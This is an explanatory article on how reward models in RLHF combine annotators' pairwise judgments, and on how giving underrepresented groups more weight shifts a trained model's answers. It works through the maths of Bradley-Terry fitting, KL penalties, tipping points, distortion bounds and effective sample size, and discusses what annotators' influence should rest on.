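# Who loses when reward models give underrepresented annotators more weight

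## How many people's judgments become one reward score

A reward model is a program that gives numerical scores to an AI system's answers. Developers train it on the choices of people, called annotators, who read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then use the reward model's scores to train a language model, such as a chatbot. A few dozen annotators may shape a system that serves millions of people, and they are rarely a fair sample of its users. Some groups are underrepresented, meaning their share of these choices, called preference data, is smaller than their share of the population the model serves.

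Developers can compensate for a group's underrepresentation among annotators by giving its judgments more weight. Nobody loses if all groups prefer the same answers, but when groups disagree and have to share one model, more influence for one group means less for another, and some people may get worse answers than before. Who loses, and how much, depends first of all on how training combines many people's choices into a single score.

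### From comparisons to a trained model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first take a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on example conversations until it answers questions. Next they collect people's comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy, which is formally a probability distribution over answers.

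Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

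To fit the scores, developers minimise the log loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.1 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning, and about 2.3 if it gave that answer a 10% chance. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset. The loss calculation uses the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer from each comparison, but not who made the choice.

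The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its scores too hard can drift into repetition or nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become than it was at the start. The policy is then trained to maximise

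average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Lambert derives: it takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A score gap of 1 between two answers thus multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, a modest lead in the reward model becomes near certainty in the policy.

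Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, trains the policy directly on the same comparisons. Its loss has the same form, so it still matters whose comparisons count. Many developers also use AI judges instead of humans for part of the data. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the proportion of human to AI judgments used for the latest models.

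### The weights in every dataset

Suppose the annotators fall into groups, by a recorded trait such as age or country, or by similar tastes. For a given pair of answers, let p₁ be the share of group 1 that prefers A, p₂ the share of group 2, and so on. Let w₁, w₂ and the rest be the group weights: the share of the training objective that comes from each group's judgments. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a single reward model fitted with the log loss aims at the weighted average

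p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

If the reward model gives A a probability q of winning, group 1's average loss is −[p₁ log q + (1 − p₁) log(1 − q)]. The weighted sum of the groups' losses is −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], which depends on the groups' preferences only through their weighted average, p. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p.

Suppose group 1 supplies 80% of a dataset's comparisons and prefers A nine times in ten, while group 2 supplies the other 20% and prefers A one time in ten. The average preference for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.05 in favour of A. Like-minded annotators who each preferred A 74% of the time would produce the same scores, so nobody could tell from the reward model alone whether the annotators all leaned mildly towards A or were sharply divided.

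For a single pair the result is exact. With three or more answers it is approximate, because an average of two groups' Bradley-Terry probabilities is usually not a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the fit can only produce the closest scores. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the shared reward model and one trained on a single group's preferences. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and shrinks as the group's weight rises.

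Every dataset has group weights, even if nobody chose them. By default, a group's weight is its share of the comparisons, which can differ considerably from its share of the annotators. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions with a web browser, 56 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons, and the top five provided around half. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a core team of about 30 workers, roughly half from the freelance site Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of a week's comparisons, because they were paid by the task and tended to do more work. On average, each of them therefore had about four to six times the weight of an Upwork worker.

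Changing the weights takes very little code. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) first averages the loss over each annotator's comparisons, so that annotators who made more comparisons don't count for more. It then multiplies each average by a weight chosen to make the pool of annotators resemble the population. Upweighting a group means raising its weight above its share of the data, either by multiplying its loss in this way or by drawing its comparisons more often.

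Developers can also change annotators' weights before fitting the reward model. When several annotators judge the same pair, some developers keep only the majority's verdict. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this as one option. In the example above, a large panel drawn in the same proportions would almost always choose A, and the 26% of judgments that went the other way would be dropped from the data. On pairs like that one, majority voting cuts group 2's influence from a fifth to almost nothing.

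### Three ways to be a minority

A group may be a small part of the population, have few annotators in the data, or hold preferences that few others share. Discussions of annotator bias often conflate these situations, but any one can occur without the others.

The annotators of InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF in chatbots, were unrepresentative of the world's population. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies collect RLHF data, reports that 90% of them had an undergraduate or master's education, though most of the world's adults have no degree. Southeast Asia supplied 53% of the annotators but has less than a tenth of the world's people. The survey found no comparable information for GPT-4 and its successors.

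Rare preferences are harder to detect because annotators also disagree for other reasons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that its annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The remaining disagreement includes differences between groups, differences between individuals, and mistakes. Mistakes alone may account for a good part of it, since *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. The same survey warns against inferring a person's judgments from their group. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) suggests that in some datasets the variation comes more from individual taste than from demographics.

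Weighting annotators by demographic group changes the weighted average only when preferences differ between groups. Giving more weight to a group with few annotators has no effect if they prefer each response at the same rate as everyone else. If a rare preference is spread evenly across all groups, no set of demographic weights can increase its influence.

Coyne argues that how much weight a small group should have depends on what annotators are for. InstructGPT's developers used annotators to extend their own judgment, and screened candidates partly by agreement with the researchers. On that view, the pool doesn't need to be representative. If annotators instead provide evidence of what a community thinks, the pool should mirror the community. If they provide evidence of a fact, such as whether a remark does harm, a wide range of backgrounds matters more than exact proportions, because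 people may miss harms to groups they don't belong to. Finally, Coyne considers the view that annotators have authority of their own, as a kind of "mini-legislature". Random and representative selection would give them that authority. When a majority and a minority want very different things, Coyne thinks the evidence and authority views may call for weighting by group, but the extension view is unlikely to.

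### The PRISM dataset

Testing any of this requires data that record who made each judgment, and few public datasets do. The main exception is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the survey platform Prolific. Each filled in a questionnaire on demographics, values and wishes for AI behaviour, then held up to six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something touching their values, and two on something controversial in their community.

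Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message of each conversation. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100, and continued with the model that gave the highest-rated one. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to a pseudonymous participant and that person's profile. Researchers can turn the ratings into comparisons for training and also see how strongly someone preferred an answer. But one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60, so adding up ratings from different people is less reliable than comparing one person's ratings with each other.

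PRISM includes samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and later studies use these samples to represent the national populations. The full dataset still skews white, Western and educated.

Kirk and colleagues found that groups prefer different models. In a ranking of 21 models by participants' preferences, one model fell seven places when only people in Asia were counted, and another rose seven places when only people in Africa were. Some of this difference may arise because participants chose their own topics. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. When annotators write their own prompts, a group's weight on a particular topic can therefore be much larger or smaller than its overall share of the data.

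### Whose opinions reward models reflect

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested whose views finished reward models favour. The study gave seven openly available models 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and a softmax function (which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total) turned the scores into percentages, like the results of a poll. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched the real answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match), and ran a similar test on PRISM.

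How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on which model it was, and on PRISM the match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, varied much less from model to model. The average rank correlation across models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, so a developer who swaps one of these models for another would often still match the same groups worst. The correlation reached 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. The best-matched people came from the American South and had less formal education, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

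That does not show that annotator weights produced the ranking, because Elle tested finished models and did not trace their scores back to the training data. The measure may also explain part of the pattern. If a reward model scores the options almost equally, its percentages are nearly even, and even percentages tend to be closer to the views of a divided group than to those of a united one. Groups with strong shared views could therefore rank low whatever those views were.

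Other evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, cites earlier work in which language models' opinions were closest to those of liberal, educated, Western people, nearly the reverse of Elle's result on education. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) had language models label contentious texts. Within a dataset, different models' labels tended to agree with those of the same groups, but the groups differed between datasets. The gaps were also small, with probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55.

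Elle's reward models date mostly from 2024 or earlier, and better ones have appeared since. However, better scores on standard tests don't guarantee less bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and found that leading ones preferred sentences that went against stereotypes of race and religion, but preferred stereotyped sentences for gender and profession. When the results were averaged, the two tendencies cancelled out and the models looked neutral.

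Elle also tried the simplest remedy, which is to leave the reward model unchanged and prompt it to represent a target group. The prompts described a person from the group, asked for an answer as a member of it, or included a survey question that established membership. The effects were tiny, and most models matched the target groups better without the prompts.

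## What it means for a group to lose

Elle's scores measure how closely a reward model matches a group's opinions, but not whether its members get worse answers. When a developer changes the group weights, a group can lose on one measure and gain on another. Whether it has lost also depends on what the developer compares the new model with.

### Four measures that can disagree

Take a group, an answer y drawn from the policy, and an answer y′ drawn from a rival model. Four measures are in common use:

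- Group accuracy is the share of the group's comparisons in which r(chosen) is greater than r(rejected).
- Win rate is the probability that a random member of the group prefers y to y′.
- Mean reward is the average of r(y).
- Welfare is the average of u(y) over the group's members, where u(y) is a member's utility, a number for how much the answer is worth to that person.

Group accuracy is the easiest to measure, since it needs only comparisons that the developer kept out of training, but it is the furthest from what people experience. Suppose a reward model scores three answers 3, 1 and 0.5, and a group ranks them in the same order. Reweighting the annotators swaps the lower two scores, so the group's accuracy on the three pairs falls from 100% to 67%. If the starting model writes all three equally often and β is 0.1, the policy writes one of the lower two answers only about two times in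 a billion, both before and after the change. Nobody in the group will notice that the reward model has become worse at predicting their preferences.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version for a simplified kind of policy. Wrong scores hardly affect training if they fall on answers the starting model almost never writes. They also usually do no harm if they are below the average reward at the start of training. Adjusting accuracy to discount harmless errors usually made it a better predictor of a trained model's performance, though sometimes still a weak one.

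A group can also get worse answers while the reward model's accuracy on its preferences stays the same. Suppose the group prefers B, but the reward model scores A 0.1 higher, and new weights widen the gap to 1. The reward model ranks the pair wrongly in both cases. But if β is 0.5 and the policy was equally likely to write A or B before training, the new weights raise its probability of writing A after training from 55% to 88%.

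Experiments also find that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the answers it leads to. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that reward models tailored to individual users could rank answers well and still fail to produce answers that suited those users. A likely reason, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks test reward models on a fixed set of answers, whereas in training the reward models score whatever the policy writes.

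Win rate avoids this problem because it depends on the answers the policy gives. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that it is the only sound measure when only preference data is available. But win rate ignores how much better or worse each answer is. If a new model's answers are worth 0.05 more to nine in ten members of a group and 0.8 less to the rest, its win rate is 90%, but the group's average welfare falls by 0.035.

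How well mean reward measures a group's welfare depends on which reward model produces the scores. The shared model's scores blend in everyone else's preferences, so their mean can rise while the group's welfare falls. A reward model fitted to the group alone is better, but its zero point is arbitrary, so a developer can use it to compare two policies for the same group but not to tell which of two groups is better off.

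Most people who ask who loses are thinking of welfare, the only one of the four that nobody can observe directly. It also leaves out how an answer's benefits are spread within a group. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average utility, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of averaging them, favours the first.

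### Scores for a group's texts

Some researchers use "group fairness" differently, to mean that a reward model gives equal scores to texts associated with different groups. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on this idea in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They treated eight academic disciplines on the preprint server arXiv as social groups and took 2,000 paper abstracts from each. Each prompt asked for an abstract with a given title, and the real abstract served as the answer. Because experts had written all the abstracts, Song and colleagues assumed they were equal in quality, so a fair reward model should give each discipline the same average score.

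All eight reward models tested failed, with scores differing significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines in each model. The gap between the highest and lowest discipline, divided by the model's overall mean, ranged from about 10% to 263% and was smallest for the two models that ranked highest on a standard benchmark. But this ratio depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. By another statistic, which compares the differences between disciplines with the spread within each discipline, one of those two models was the second worst.

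These results are weak evidence about whether economists or physicists get answers they like, because no economist or physicist compared any answers. Abstracts may also be clearer in one field than in another. A gap in average scores need not affect the policy, either. Adding five points to the score of every answer to an economics prompt would produce a large gap on this benchmark, but the best policy would stay the same, because it depends only on how answers to the same prompt compare.

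### Compared with what

Suppose group 1 supplies 74% of the comparisons but makes up 60% of the population, and a developer cuts its weight to 60%. As in the earlier example, group 1 prefers A nine times in ten and everyone else prefers A one time in ten. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 1, the rate at which the policy writes A equals the weighted average preference for A, which is 69% under the old weights and 58% under the new ones. A model trained on group 1's judgments alone would write A 90% of the time.

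| Baseline | How often it writes A | Group 1's position after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| The existing model | 69% | 11 points worse |
| Weights equal to population shares | 58% | No change |
| A model for group 1 alone | 90% | 32 points worse |

The existing model is the natural baseline for users, who will notice if a new model's answers are worse. But that baseline has little moral justification if the old weights were accidental, for instance because some annotators worked faster than others. Population shares look fairer, but someone has to choose the population, and the shares would differ between the adults of one country, the model's current users and everyone who might use it.

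Comparing each group with its own best model shows how much the group gives up by sharing one. By that standard, groups with different tastes nearly always lose something, so the size of the loss matters more than whether there is one. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measure the loss by dividing the welfare a group would get from its best lottery (a fixed set of probabilities over answers) by the welfare it actually gets. They use this ratio to study policies that can give different groups different answers. A real model trained on a small group's few comparisons may fall well short of the ideal lottery.

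### Why comparisons can't show who gains more

Even with a baseline, a developer who wants to know whether a minority gains more than a majority gives up needs to know how much people care, but comparisons record only which answer people chose. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) contrast an answer that fixes a spelling mistake with one that fixes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both corrections about the same score gap. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only such choices can always find the best model, even if only one person's preferences count.

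The Bradley-Terry model does contain some information about intensity, because it assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less. Let each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let the probability of choosing A over B be

σ(η × (u(A) − u(B)))

where η sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If one person judged the same pair many times, the share of choices for A would reveal the gap in utility. Usually each person judges a pair once, so developers see only an average of these probabilities over many people. The curve σ flattens out at large gaps, which means that a very strong preference adds little more to the average than a fairly strong one. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that the answer with more wins can therefore be the one with lower average utility.

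Recording everyone's group doesn't solve the problem. Let η be 10, and let a quarter of the population be a minority group whose members value A at 1 and B at 0, so they practically always choose A. In the majority group, 73% of choices go to B. This could be because every member values B more by 0.1, or because 46% value B at 1 and A at 0 while the other 54% don't care and choose at random. If the model switches from B to A, average utility across the whole population rises by 0.175 in the first case and falls by about 0.1 in the second. A developer with only one choice per person can't tell the two cases apart.

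Voting theorists call the resulting loss distortion. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, proposed applying the idea to reward models, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked it out. They define the distortion of a training method as

best achievable average utility / average utility under the trained policy

for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the utility they could have had.

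Gölz and colleagues prove that some distortion is unavoidable by constructing a population that defeats every method. A small minority values one answer at 1 and all others at 0. The majority gets nothing from that answer and a tiny utility from each of the others. They balance the two groups so that every answer beats every other exactly half the time. The minority's favourite has by far the highest average utility, but it looks like all the rest in the data, so a method can only guess. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

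(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

however many people take part. This is about 5 when η is 10. If people give several comparisons each, the same limit applies to any method that seldom picks an answer that loses to every other by majority vote. A method that does better must sometimes choose an answer that most people reject against every alternative.

The table gives their bounds for large η. Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to RLHF that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in pairwise comparisons.

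| Method | Policy free to leave the starting model | Policy must stay close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization | At least about η, at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

RLHF can do so badly in the last column because one set of scores has to fit every comparison. In Gölz and colleagues' example, annotators mostly compare a popular answer C with A or with B, and rarely compare A with B. The fitted scores correctly rank C first but put A and B in the wrong order. If the starting model hardly ever writes C, a policy that must stay close to it can only choose between A and B, and it picks the worse one.

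These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in real populations. They also concern the average over everyone, so a policy with low distortion can still leave a particular group badly off. Brodkey and colleagues note that the guarantee for Nash learning does not apply to subgroups.

Better data would help, and Aiyer and Shao show that the number of repeat judgments needed per person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters. But they assume that repeat judgments are independent and that η is the same for everyone, so a person who is merely decisive would look like one who cares a lot. Repeat judgments are also scarce. One early dataset from LM Arena, a public site for comparing models, had fewer than three votes per user.

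Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. This took 6 to 10% longer than plain comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on the same scale. But this removes the differences in intensity between people that a comparison of groups would need. Without this scaling, richer annotators would probably have more influence.

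### Who is owed influence

Many people would object to a cut in their group's weight even if it raised welfare, because they think the group is entitled to its say. Coyne's three views of annotators (as extensions of the developer, as evidence, and as authorities) lead to different conclusions about such complaints.

The argument for extension starts from a company's ownership of its product. The company has a stake in how the product talks, including its reputation, but its staff can't judge every answer, so they hire annotators to judge as they would. On this view, an annotator's weight should depend on agreement with the staff, and no group is owed any weight. Neither a majority group that loses influence nor a minority that never had any has grounds for complaint. Coyne finds this reasonable for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. The objection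 is that on more serious matters it lets a few unelected people decide for everyone else. But it does make clear who is responsible when an answer does harm.

Treating annotators as evidence assumes that they can be right or wrong about something. When the question is what a community finds offensive, weights should equal population shares, so that the pool mirrors the community. The group that went from 74% to 60% has then lost only an advantage that came from sampling error. When the question is one of fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, annotators who know more should get more weight. This could give a small group far more than its population share on harms its members are well placed to notice, and less on other subjects. But a developer who doesn't know the right answers will struggle to tell which annotators are reliable. And on some questions, reasonable people disagree and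 no standard can settle the matter, so there is no right answer for annotators to be evidence of.

Coyne's case for authority applies to those questions, and has roughly four premises:

1. Some questions about how a model should behave have no answer that facts or shared standards can settle.
2. A decision on such a question can bind people because of who made it, whether or not it is correct.
3. A random or representative group has some standing to decide for the population it comes from.
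4. The developer has agreed to follow that group's decisions.

If all four hold, the developer should do as the annotators decide, and the obvious weights are again population shares. Majority rule is the usual way to settle the remaining disputes, and it is easier to accept when the losers on one question can expect to win on others. A group that is always outvoted can't expect that. Coyne notes that some people therefore want minorities to have influence even when their numbers are too small to earn it. A related axiom in voting theory, proportionality, ties a group's share of the outcome to its size.

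The third and fourth premises are the weakest in practice. Freelancers who signed up for paid work are not a random sample of any population, and nobody elected them. Developers also write the instructions, choose how to combine the judgments and can dismiss annotators, so annotators probably have no authority over them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them, and that a company could do the same. The company would then have to accept results it dislikes. If it advertises representative annotators but removes those who disagree with its staff, it still makes the decisions itself while appearing to pass on some of the responsibility.

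## How changing the weights changes the model's answers

A developer can give a group more influence only by changing the weights in the training objective. The answers people get then depend on how the new weights change the reward model's scores and how strongly training optimizes the policy for those scores.

The earlier example is enough to follow a change through both: a majority with 80% of the comparisons prefers A nine times in ten, and a minority with the other 20% prefers A one time in ten. A and B could be two kinds of answer, such as blunt and gentle criticism of an essay. If w is the minority's group weight, the reward model's fitted preference for A (the probability it gives A of being chosen) is

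p = 0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.1 × w = 0.9 − 0.8w

With w at 0.2, p is 0.74, as before. If the developer counts each minority judgment twice, the minority's share of the weight rises to 0.4/1.2, or a third, and p falls to 0.63. If each one counts four times, the two groups have equal weight, p is 0.5, and A and B get the same score. The arithmetic is the same whether the developer picks the weights by hand, takes them from methods for choosing citizens' assemblies, or lets them adapt during training.

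### Where the answer flips

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that when there are two answers, the best policy writes each of them in proportion to

starting probability × (fitted preference)^(1/β)

This is the exp(r/β) rule from before, rewritten for a single pair. Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the fitted preferences to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the policy writes A if the starting model writes A and B equally often.

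| Each minority judgment counts | Minority's group weight | Fitted preference for A | A with no penalty | A with β = 0.1 | A with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 20% | 74% | 100% | 99.997% | 74% |
| Twice | 33% | 63% | 100% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Three times | 43% | 56% | 100% | 91% | 56% |
| Four times | 50% | 50% | Tie | 50% | 50% |
| Five times | 56% | 46% | 0% | 14% | 46% |
| Six times | 60% | 42% | 0% | 4% | 42% |

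With no penalty, the policy writes whichever answer scores higher, every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a 51% majority that gets its way on every occasion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes such a policy as one that ignores minority preferences, but once minority judgments count more than four times, it ignores the majority's instead. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that near a tie, an arbitrarily small shift in the groups' shares is enough to reverse the policy completely, and that Nash learning has the same flaw. (With more than two answers, they show, unpenalised RLHF picks the one with the highest Borda count, a score used in ranked voting.)

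A penalty (β) of 0.1 makes the flip only slightly more gradual. At the original weights, a member of the majority would prefer the policy's answer to the other one 90% of the time. Doubling the weight of minority judgments lowers that to 89.7%, tripling it lowers it to 83%, and multiplying it by five lowers it to 22%. The minority gains as much as the majority loses, so doubling its weight barely helps it. With β at 0.01, A falls from 98% of answers to 2% as the minority's weight rises from 3.8 to 4.2 times its original value.

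As underrepresented annotators get more weight, the majority can lose almost nothing over a wide range and then almost everything just past a tipping point. A developer who tries a modest increase and sees no harm has therefore learned very little about a larger one. The tipping point depends on how strongly each group feels about each pair of answers, so the same weights will flip some answers and leave others unchanged.

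With β at 1, the policy matches the fitted preference, and every change in the weights shows up in the answers. The majority also does worse before any reweighting, because the policy already produces B 26% of the time. The choice of β can affect the majority more than the group weights do. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 without changing the weights leaves a majority member about 21 percentage points worse off, nearly three times the loss from tripling the minority's weight at β = 0.1.

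Researchers disagree about what causes the exaggeration. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. The table supports the second explanation, since removing the penalty makes the policy more extreme. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* likewise finds that the best policy tends to concentrate its probability when the penalty is weak. But a narrower criticism from Slocum and colleagues still holds. The single number β controls both how varied the answers are and how close the policy stays to the starting model, so a developer can't adjust one without the other.

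They split the penalty into two parts with separate strengths. In theory, setting the part that rewards variety to a strength of 1 makes the policy follow the fitted preferences in proportion, apart from the pull of the starting model. In their experiments, a setting between that and standard training worked best, because quality fell when the answers became too varied. They suspect that noise in the data caused the drop. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the Anthropic dataset they used, and much of that is probably random error. A proportional policy reproduces these errors along with minority tastes instead of filtering both out by exaggerating the majority view.

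The effect of reweighting also depends on the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and divides their differences in reward by the standard deviation of those rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO therefore combines the reward with the starting model by a different rule from the one above. If the sampled answers differ only in being A or B, the standard deviation is proportional to the gap between the two scores, so the gap cancels out. Doubling or tripling the minority's weight would then have no effect, however strong the penalty, unless it changed which answer scored higher. Real answers also differ in other ways, such as accuracy and length, so the cancellation is only partial.

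### The pull of the starting model

Real starting models don't write A and B equally often. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and found that it usually assigned one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences over the same pairs were much more even. Length is one likely reason for Llama's imbalance, because each added word lowers a text's probability. The imbalance between two broad kinds of answer may be smaller than the imbalance between two particular texts.

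The minority weight at which the two answers become equally likely depends on how often the starting model writes each one. If it writes A only 1% of the time and β is 0.1, the trained policy still writes A 99.7% of the time under the original weights. Doubling the minority's weight cuts that to about 70%, and the two answers become equally likely when each minority judgment counts about 2.2 times. If the starting model writes A 99% of the time, they become equally likely at about 7.1 times. The same change of weights can therefore hurt the majority a lot on one prompt and not at all on another, even if each group's preferences are the same on both.

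A strong KL penalty doesn't in itself protect minorities. With β at 1 and a starting model that writes A 1% of the time, the policy writes A less than 3% of the time, although the reward model's fitted preference for A is 74%. Xiao and colleagues designed a replacement for the penalty that aims to make the policy match the reward model regardless of how often the starting model writes each answer. It reduced the mismatch by 29% in Llama-2-7B and 41% in a smaller model.

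### Prompts without a conflict

If p₁ is the majority's preference for A, p₂ is the minority's, and w is the minority's weight, the fitted preference is p₁ − (p₁ − p₂)w. Changing w therefore has an effect proportional to the gap between the groups, and no effect where they agree. They probably agree on many prompts, such as those that ask for a working computer program.

When one group is indifferent, the result depends on which group it is. If the minority chooses at random while the majority still prefers A nine times in ten, p is 0.9 − 0.4w, which stays above 0.5 however much the minority's judgments count. With β at 0.1 and fourfold weights for the minority, the policy still writes A 99.98% of the time. With β at 1, the same weights cut A from 82% to 70%, which makes the majority worse off without benefiting the minority.

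If the majority is indifferent and the minority prefers B nine times in ten, the fitted preference for A is 0.42 under the original weights, and with β at 0.1 the policy writes B 96% of the time. The minority usually gets the answer it prefers without any upweighting, because the weak penalty turns a slight lead for B into near certainty. The same mechanism can remove variety that nobody objects to. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, people have no strong preference between two synonyms, but the trained policy nearly always uses one of them.

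Choices alone can't show that a group is indifferent, though. If its members are instead evenly divided, half of them lose when the policy converges to B.

A developer could try to concentrate the extra weight on pairs where it does others little harm. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) comes close to this. Its method starts from a global reward model. When training on a minority's comparisons, it gives less weight to pairs where the global model strongly favours the answer the minority annotator rejected, and more to pairs where the global model is almost neutral. The paper's reasoning is that small disagreements may show subtle but real cultural differences, while large ones may be annotators' mistakes. But large disagreements can also be the ones that matter most to the minority, so a rule like this protects the majority partly by discounting the minority's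 most distinctive preferences.

### Fewer judgments than it seems

Upweighting has a statistical cost as well, because the fitted preference comes to depend more heavily on a few people's judgments. Survey researchers measure this cost with the effective sample size, which *weightflow* (2026), a software package for weighting surveys, calculates from a formula due to the statistician Leslie Kish. It simplifies to

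effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The formula comes from comparing variances. If independent judgments all have variance s², their weighted average has variance s² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)². An average of n equally weighted judgments has variance s²/n. The effective sample size is the n that makes these two variances equal.

If a developer pays for 100 judgments and gives the 80 from the majority a weight of 1 and the 20 from the minority a weight of 4, the weights add up to 160 and their squares to 400. The effective sample size is then 160²/400 = 64, so the 100 judgments provide only as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

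The extra noise distorts the model's answers most near the tipping point. If those 100 judgments are all the evidence about a kind of prompt, the standard error of the fitted preference is 3.75 percentage points, compared with 3 points under equal weights. At fourfold weight the true value is 50%. A chance error of one standard error in A's favour raises it to 53.75%, and with β at 0.1 the policy then writes A 82% of the time. With the same error against A, the policy writes A 18% of the time. Under the original weights, errors of this size would hardly change the answers.

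*balance* (2023), another weighting package, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the quantity being measured. The groups in the example disagree, so the weights are related to it, but the formula still gives the right figure because both groups are equally consistent. If the minority chose at random instead, the 100 judgments would be worth only about 36. The judgments are also worth less if a few annotators made most of them, because one person's judgments tend to be similar.

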